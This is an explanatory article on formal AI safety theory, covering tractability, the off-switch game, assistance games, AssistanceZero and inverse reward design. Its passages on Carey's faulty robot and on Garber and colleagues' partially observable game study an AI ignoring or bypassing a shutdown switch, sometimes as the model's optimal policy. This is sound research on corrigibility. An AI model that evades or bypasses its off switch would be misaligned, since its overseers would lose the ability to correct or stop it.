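# Runnable algorithms, experiments and uncomputable ideal agents in formal AI safety papers

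## What does it mean for a safety theory to come with an algorithm?

AI safety researchers study how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Some of them work formally, which means they write a mathematical model of an agent (anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) and prove what it would do. Their papers come in two broad forms.

One kind of paper defines a decision problem small enough to solve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices: act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The other kind defines an ideal agent, which reasons or acts perfectly with no limit on computing time, and proves theorems about it even though no computer could run it. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *Embedded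 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's response.

One claim about how the wider field received this work is that machine learning venues took safety theory mainly when it came with an algorithm, an experiment or a tractable solution. Call this the acceptance hypothesis. It sounds like a claim about a single quality, something like "runnable". In fact it runs together at least four:

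- The object under study is computable: some program could produce it.
- The object is tractable: a program could produce it in a reasonable time at some stated size.
- The paper gives an algorithm, written out so that a reader could implement it.
- Somebody ran the algorithm in an experiment and reported the result.

Telling these apart takes some vocabulary from planning and from the theory of computation.

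### A robot with a battery

Suppose a cleaning robot's battery is either full or low, and every hour the robot can clean or recharge. Recharging earns nothing and always fills the battery. Cleaning earns 1 point. An hour of cleaning on a full battery leaves it low half the time. On a low battery, the robot gets stranded half the time and loses 6 points, and someone has to carry it back to the charger, which leaves the battery full. Otherwise the battery stays low.

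The points are the reward. A policy is a rule that names an action for every situation. With two battery levels and two actions there are only four policies, so anyone can check them all. Suppose a point is worth a tenth less for each hour of delay. For the policy "clean when full, recharge when low", write V for its total expected value starting from a full battery. Then

V = 1 + 0.9 × (½ V + ½ × 0.9 V),

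which gives V = 1/0.145, or about 6.9 points. Cleaning all the time comes to −3.5. The two policies that recharge on a full battery never leave the charger and earn 0.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. The past matters only through the present state. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey that first appeared in 1995, counts M to the power N policies for an MDP with N states and M actions. That number is small for two states, but for a hundred states and two actions it is about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion policies a second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking every policy takes exponential time because each added state multiplies the number of policies by M.

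Policy iteration is a better method. It starts from any policy, computes its value by solving N equations in N unknowns, switches to a better action in every state that has one, and repeats until nothing improves. One round takes on the order of N³ + MN² steps, or about a million for the hundred-state problem, and the number of rounds stays manageable at a fixed discount rate. Policy iteration then runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call such problems "tractable".

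Even for MDPs, an algorithm can be too slow to use. If policy iteration updates only one state per round, always the lowest-numbered one that can improve, then on some MDPs with N states it steps through 2^(N/2−2) policies before it finds the best. That is about 280 trillion policies for a hundred states, on a problem that other methods solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time guarantee does not ensure speed in practice either. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves every MDP in polynomial time, but Littman and colleagues reported that the algorithms with this guarantee ran so slowly that people rarely used them. They also knew of no "strongly polynomial" method, one whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. That gap has since closed. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!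 And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has announced such an algorithm for linear programming, and any such algorithm yields one for MDPs.

If the battery gauge is taped over, the robot sees only how fast its brushes turn. The states and rewards are the same as before, but the state is now hidden, so the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best action now depends on everything the robot has seen and done so far. Much safety theory uses this kind of model because what a human wants is hidden from the agent.

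Finding the best policy is much harder when the state is hidden. Fully observed problems can be solved in polynomial time, but finding the best policy for a POMDP with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), meaning that no single program can do it for every such problem. Fixing a finite number of steps makes the problem computable, because only finitely many plans are left to compare, though the computation may still be far too slow.

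### Answers that arrive without notice

A function is computable if some program can take any input, produce the exact answer (or an answer to any required precision) and then halt, however long that takes. The digits of π are computable because a program can return the digit at any given position. Perfect play at chess is also computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an exhaustive search of the game tree would solve chess given unlimited computing power.

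The standard example of an uncomputable function is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program answers this correctly in every case. There is still a simple way to guess, which is to start with the answer "it runs forever", run the program, and change the answer to "it stops" if it ever does. The guess changes at most once and ends up right for every program, but while the program is running, nobody can tell whether the current guess is final. Functions with a guessing procedure like this are called limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare the procedure to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the procedure ran long enough, but how long is enough is unknown.

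The wait can be very long even for tiny programs. A Turing machine is a simple formal model of a computer, with a few internal states, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, starting from a blank tape. We can approximate S(5) by running all the five-state machines in parallel and recording the number of steps in the longest run that has halted so far. This number never falls, and it eventually reaches S(5) and stays there.

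The search for the fifth Busy Beaver value followed a version of this process. A competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a machine that stopped after 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stopped after 47,176,870. This was the right answer, but nobody knew that until a proof was completed in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which uses a computer proof checker to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. One of those machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found out that it never stops just by running it.

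The six-state record-holder can't be simulated directly because it runs for more steps than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. There is also no general formula for how long to wait before concluding that a machine will never stop. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine stops by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

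Leike and Hutter think that in safety-relevant theory, any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable. Otherwise no ordinary computer can even approach the ideal, so it can't guide practical work. They prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit-computable.

### How the four properties come apart

Computability is the weakest of the four, and proving it for a single fixed object establishes almost nothing. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. Only finitely many policies differ over those steps, so the best one fits in a finite table, and a program that stores the table exists even if nobody knows which table it is. In the same sense, a one-line program that prints 47,176,870 computed S(5) correctly decades before anyone could tell it from a program that printed a wrong value. Computability is more informative when one program must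 handle a whole family of cases, though a paper can show that such a program exists without writing it down.

A paper can also give a complete algorithm that nobody could use. The clearest case is the logical inductor in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm is explicit and computable, but it finds its probabilities by brute-force search. The paper leaves the running time unspecified and calls the result "ultimately impractical".

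"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reduces the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone to one short expression, so there is hardly anything for an algorithm to compute. A reader can evaluate the expression by hand when the robot's beliefs are simple, and the paper plots it for other beliefs. Simulating a thousand robots would add little, because it would only estimate a number that the formula already gives. An experiment with people could test whether the model describes real overseers, but not whether the mathematics is right.

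Graph methods are fast for another reason. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. In one example, they ask whether a university's system for predicting applicants' grades has any use for an applicant's gender. The answer depends on which paths in the graph can carry information, a property called d-separation. *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2022) explains that an older procedure, the Bayes-ball algorithm, checks d-separation in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, so the test would be quick even on a very large diagram. Everitt and colleagues state their criteria as theorems and apply them to small diagrams by eye, without training an agent.

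Safety researchers often run experiments in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves between square cells. A successful run on a few dozen cells shows that the algorithm works at that size, but not that it is tractable at larger sizes. Experiments can also accompany an uncomputable theory, if somebody builds and tests a program that approximates the theory's ideal agent. AIXI has inspired such programs. Whether the theory then "came with" an experiment is a matter of judgement, particularly when the theory and the program appeared in different papers.

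All this makes the acceptance hypothesis ambiguous as worded. Its three conditions are joined by "or", so *The Off-Switch Game* supports it if a closed formula counts as a tractable solution, but counts against it if referees wanted an experiment. If the conditions are read broadly enough, they cover nearly every formal paper except those about ideal agents, and the hypothesis amounts to the claim that papers about ideal agents did badly. Acceptances alone also cannot establish the word "mainly", since that requires knowing how many papers without an algorithm or an experiment were submitted and what happened to them.

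### Which venues count

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at refereed conferences. NeurIPS (called NIPS before 2018), ICML and ICLR are the large general conferences on machine learning. AAAI and IJCAI cover all of artificial intelligence, including planning, logic and game theory. UAI, on reasoning and decisions under uncertainty, and COLT, on the mathematics of learning, are smaller and more open to theory papers. Specialist meetings include AGI for artificial general intelligence, TARK for the theory of knowledge and rationality, and ITP for interactive theorem proving, the writing of proofs that a computer checks. Most of the big conferences also host workshops, which are short meetings on a single theme with lighter refereeing. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can present a paper there and submit it to a conference's main programme later.

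Safety theory has appeared at all of these levels, so "mainstream" needs a definition before anyone counts papers. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of logical induction, went to TARK. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks a solvable problem in more general terms, went to the AGI conference. We can't infer much from either venue about how a machine learning referee would have judged the paper, but the second example shows that appearing at a specialist venue doesn't prove a paper was about something unrunnable. Workshop papers can seem more mainstream than they were, because "presented at NeurIPS" may mean that a paper passed the main programme's referees or only that a workshop's organisers accepted it.

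The choice of venues can decide whether the hypothesis holds. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not even limit-computable appeared at UAI in 2015. That paper is outside the scope of a hypothesis about only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but it is evidence against one about the refereed main programmes of those three plus AAAI, IJCAI, UAI and COLT. Whoever chooses the venues has to do so by subject and refereeing, before looking at which papers they accepted. Calling a venue mainstream because its referees ask for experiments would make the hypothesis true by definition.

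## How are the off-switch game and the assistance game solved?

In both the off-switch game and the assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. The off-switch game takes a few lines of algebra to solve. The assistance game, the more general model behind it, is much harder, and the first program that could handle a large version came nine years after the game was published.

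### The off-switch game, move by move

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action, such as booking a flight for a human. Let U be what the action is worth to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

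Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to do well by the human.

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its value in advance is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. A robot that doesn't wait must pick between acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. So the advantage of waiting is

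Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, and so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that Δ is strictly positive if the robot gives nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, so even a robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan does better by asking. The human's decision reveals the sign of U at no loss to the robot, and such information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

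Suppose the flight is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the human blocks the flight if it is worth −3. The robot therefore gains 1.2 in expected value by leaving the off switch alone, which doubles its expected payoff.

If the human presses the wrong button 20 percent of the time, the good flight goes ahead with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.68, which is still more than the 1.2 from acting. At an error rate of 40 percent, waiting is worth only 0.96, so the robot should act. For an error rate e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 3.6e, so it beats acting only when e is below one third.

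At 50 percent the human chooses at random, so waiting is worth 0.6, half the value of acting. The robot never has a positive incentive to preserve a switch triggered by something unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike. The incentive depends on the human knowing something the robot doesn't and acting on it.

The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot learns. If the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the flight is worth +4, acting is worth 3.65 and waiting for a flawless human is worth 3.8. A human error rate of just under 4 percent now removes the advantage. A robot that is completely certain of U will wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so a big red off switch would be a bad idea.

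Their own treatment of error is subtler than a flat rate. Their human makes mistakes often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is, following the curve π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where π is the probability of letting the action go ahead and a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting becomes

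Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because these corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

The figures in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 IJCAI paper plot Δ for different values of μ, σ and β, and show some calculations for a designer who could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. None of this required training an agent. The extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but lowers the value it produces, which peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose between.

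### The assistance game

The off-switch game has one decision and one unknown number, and the assistance game extends the idea to many steps and many possible goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, NIPS 2016) defines the assistance game as an MDP with two players, a human H and a robot R. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and both players know in advance how likely each one is.

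At the start only the human sees θ. From then on both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes their expected total reward.

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function by watching them act. It usually assumes the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human may do better by teaching the robot, even if that earns less immediate reward. In one of the paper's examples, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items of her choice while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

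If θ is 0.49, an expert working alone would make two staples, for 1.02 points. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, for 45.9 points. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 points, but the robot makes 50 of each, for 50 points. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) points and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and, by symmetry, 51/92. An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

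This example has three human actions and two rounds. In general, a game between partners who see different things is a decentralised POMDP, and the known algorithms for solving one take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The hidden state is the world state together with θ, and the past matters only through the present state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

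The drawback is that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. A rule assigns one of the human's actions to every possible goal θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, where |A_H| is the number of human actions and |Θ| the number of possible goals. The coordinator therefore has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options at every step, where |A_R| is the number of robot actions. With three actions for each player, it has 27 options for two possible goals, 2,187 for six, and about 10 billion for twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very challenging.

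Their experiment used a different method. A simulated human steered a robot around a two-dimensional grid for the first half of an episode, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. Reward depended on how close the robot was to certain landmarks (3 in one condition, 10 in the other), each with a weight between −1 and 1 that the robot learned by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The human gave either an expert demonstration, which maximised her own reward, or an instructive one. To produce an instructive demonstration, the program looked for a path that scored well and also resembled what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those weights.

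The experiment compared both kinds of demonstration on 500 sampled sets of weights. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and less error on two other measures, and the differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). In one illustrated run, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns about little else, while the instructive path visits both rewarding areas. A follow-up experiment varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from the demonstration, while one that assumes the human acts perfectly can't distinguish between the many goals that would produce the same path.

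Neither the paper's algorithm nor its experiment involved solving the POMDP. The experiment tested whether teaching works better than simply demonstrating skilled behavior when the robot's learning rule is fixed. The reduction remained a theorem, and it assumes that someone can program both players, including the human, to follow an agreed plan, which the paper itself calls infeasible in reality.

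### Making larger games solvable

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the human's rules from the search. Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last step, so when they reach a given step, they already have the robot's planned response to everything the human might do next. Because the human knows θ and sees the state, the algorithm can compute her best action for each θ directly and discard every other rule. The number of options per step falls from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|, and the answer is still optimal.

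The new method was compared with the standard one on a cooking game, in which a human and a robot each add one ingredient or nothing at every step, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new method solved six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed the new method more than adding recipes did, and a third ingredient raised its time to five seconds.

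The solutions included some behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one game, the human wants either soup or a sandwich. She adds tomatoes at once if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it which recipe to make. This pair always made the right dish, while a robot that assumed she was cooking alone failed up to half the time. The method also allows for human error, as long as the probability of each human action depends on how good that action is. In simulations with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the human acted to teach the robot, even if she did so imperfectly. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and 40 percent if she wasn't.

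Later work found games that a short calculation can solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a block-building task with two target shapes. The first shape requires the next block to go on the side, and the second allows it on the side or on top. If the robot gives the first shape probability b and assumes that the human builds as if alone, its belief rises only to 2b/(1 + b) when she puts a block on the side. When b is below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever she does, even if she wants the first. If she instead chooses her blocks to show which shape she wants, and the robot expects this, it can identify the shape from one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a certain class of games, a single round of each player responding to the other gives the optimal pair of strategies.

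*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a fast algorithm can do in assistance games more broadly. The players repeat a one-step game many times, and the human's preference changes from round to round. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms still run in polynomial time, and over many rounds their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

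### AssistanceZero

A guarantee of this kind covers the worst case, and a particular game may be much easier. In *AssistanceZero* (ICML 2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues gave up guarantees and trained a neural network to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Only the human sees the blueprint. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

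Solving the assistance game starts with a fixed model of how the human behaves. This makes the human part of the environment, so the assistant's task is an ordinary POMDP with no search over decision rules. The resulting policy is a good response to that model of the human, but it may not belong to the best possible pair of human and assistant policies.

Even this was too hard for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learns by trial and error from the reward, and an assistant that doesn't know the goal places most blocks wrongly, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best variant of PPO, which had extra help in training, contributed 7 percent of the house.

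AssistanceZero predicts the human's goal separately from choosing how to act on that prediction. It adapts AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to determine what happens after each move and who wins. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two extra outputs, one that predicts the block type at every location in the finished house and one that predicts the human's next action. The search uses these predictions in place of the rules. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158.

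The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with them. After ten minutes, the people had completed 80 percent of the house on average. Models trained only to maximise reward built far too fast, and one had finished every house by then. Models trained only to imitate the recordings predicted single actions well, but their small errors added up, and the best of them had completed 41 percent. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75 percent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

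They then compared it with two assistants trained roughly as language models are. One had learned to predict human building actions, as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other went on to imitate an expert human assistant, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. All three worked with the same simulated human on houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
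|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with human participants, each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three helpers. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest on its own.

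Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are a "tractable framework". This is true in the everyday sense that the program ran and was useful, but it doesn't mean that anyone can find the optimal pair of policies in polynomial time. The comparison also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they hope to replace, because it was hard to apply to this game. They suggest treating chat messages as actions so that a language model would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes up this idea, using an assistance-game POMDP to decide when a conversational assistant should ask what the user meant.

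### What the guarantee of deference assumes

Better algorithms don't help if the model is wrong. The proof that waiting is never worse uses the robot's own beliefs about U, so it protects the human only if those beliefs are sound. In the flight example, suppose the designers left the −3 case out of the robot's prior, even though the flight is still bad 40 percent of the time. The robot is then certain that U is +4, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any doubt about the human's judgement will make it act without waiting.

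*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) works through a game of this kind. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead, and the robot doesn't allow for this possibility. The faulty robot always takes the risky option, whatever the human tells it. In the 5 percent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points. This lowers the human's expected score by 2.5 points, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected score is negative.

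Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her, and the expected value is 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the button, the faulty one does, and the expected value is negative again. Carey concludes that the theorems do not replace a working shutdown button, which should depend on one small verified piece of code instead of an entire prior.

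Freedman and Gleave replied in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The reply is fair, but it doesn't refute Carey's comparison, because an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, and this one works only if the robot's model of human values is right. Freedman and Gleave also questioned three other assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that asking carries no penalty. The last one matters in the flight example, where the robot stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 1.2 points. They suggest treating corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as a matter of degree.

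A different objection survives even when the robot's beliefs are correct, the human is rational and asking is free. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an AI has some code that would delete files on the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

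| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which type of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that a question means modern code, so she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so the AI should sometimes bypass the off switch even when both players are ideal and have the same goal.

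Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, which covers the original game, and that it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. Between these cases, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the game with three operating system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the human sees only the first digit. When she sees the full version number, the best pair of policies has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send messages can also make it defer less. In one family of examples, adding one available message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking, but full deference is optimal again if the AI can communicate everything it has observed.

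The policies that bypass the switch serve the human best by the model's measure of payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything a person cares about. In that case, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a worry. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice. They also prove that finding the optimal pair of policies in these games is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. The problem becomes easy again if the human ignores what the AI's question implies and decides on her own information alone, but the pair may then get a lower payoff.

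Some later designs make the AI defer for reasons other than uncertainty about what the human wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many states, the AI's reason to ask comes from a learned reward structure. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five objectives, including deference, keeping the switch accessible and truthfulness, and weights them so that task reward can never outweigh the others. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round of an adapted version of the partially observable game.

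## What does inverse reward design compute, and what did its experiments test?

When a robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want, its safety depends on its beliefs about what they want. Inverse reward design derives those beliefs from a reward function that a designer has already written. The robot treats the function as evidence about the designer's goal rather than as the goal itself.

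*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the problem with an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass, and the robot behaves well in her tests. Later it meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her function assigns lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

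Alice's function is a proxy for her true reward. It worked on grass and dirt, so it is good evidence about what she wants there. But a function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the proxy is not evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

### From a proxy to a probability distribution

The method needs a few symbols:

- ξ is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions.
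- φ(ξ) is a list of the trajectory's features, such as its number of steps and of grass cells.
- w is a list of weights, one per feature. The reward w·φ(ξ) multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.
- w* stands for the true weights and w̃ for the proxy weights that Alice wrote.
- M̃ is the training environment, an MDP without a reward function.
- φ̃ is the average of the features in M̃ when the robot follows w̃.
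- β measures how good a reward designer Alice is assumed to be.

The probability that Alice writes a given proxy is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The product w*·φ̃ is the true reward that the robot earns in training by following the proxy, so Alice tends to write proxies that lead to behaviour she likes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very large β she almost always chooses the best proxy available. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of any candidate w for the true weights:

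P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ) dv.

P(w) is the robot's prior belief. In the normalising term Z̃(w), v ranges over all the proxies Alice could have written, and φ̃ᵥ is the average of the training features under proxy v.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take a dirt path of six steps or a shortcut of four steps, two of them on grass. Alice can write one of two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that leads the robot along the dirt. Before seeing her choice, the robot assigns equal probability to a true weight of −3 or 0 on each grass cell, and β is 1. If the weight is −3, the dirt path scores −6 and the shortcut −10, so Alice would choose the dirt proxy with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or 98 percent. If the weight is 0, the shortcut scores −4, and she would choose the dirt proxy with probability 12 percent. After seeing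 her choice, the robot assigns 89 percent probability to Alice disliking grass (a weight of −3).

All of this information comes from the denominator, Z̃, because the dirt path has no grass on it and the numerator is therefore e⁻⁶ for both weights. The robot learns about grass only by considering the other reward functions Alice could have written.

Z̃ has only two terms when there are two proxies, but with continuous weights it is an integral over infinitely many, and finding φ̃ᵥ for each one requires solving a planning problem. Z̃ also depends on w, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares candidate values of w. Statisticians call such a problem "doubly intractable".

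### Two ways to approximate it

The sampling approximation draws a finite set of proxies, solves the training environment for each, stores the resulting features and replaces the integral with a sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate w in its own sum. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behaviour that is best for w gives the largest term possible. The program can reuse the stored features, so it has to solve only one more planning problem for each new candidate.

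The demonstration approximation compares the chosen behaviour with other trajectories instead of other proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This is the normalising term from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot solves the training environment with Alice's proxy and computes the average features φ̃. It then infers a reward as if it had watched β expert demonstrations with those features. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is. In the grass example, this approximation also gives 89 percent, because β is 1 and each proxy leads to exactly one route.

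Under both approximations, adding the same amount to a feature on every trajectory doesn't change the posterior. For example, if every route begins in the same cell, the robot doesn't conclude that Alice likes that cell, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this invariance, but they don't bound the error of either approximation. In terms of the acceptance hypothesis, the exact posterior is intractable, and they offer an algorithm that approximates it.

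### Why the planner has to be cautious

The robot may later encounter lava, which appeared in no training trajectory. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, so the robot's belief about it stays at the prior. In this example, the prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10. The safe route takes eight steps, and a shortcut over one lava cell takes six.

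| Lava weight | Shortcut | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −8 |
| 0 | −6 | −8 |
| +10 | +4 | −8 |
| Average | −6 | −8 |
| Worst case | −16 | −8 |

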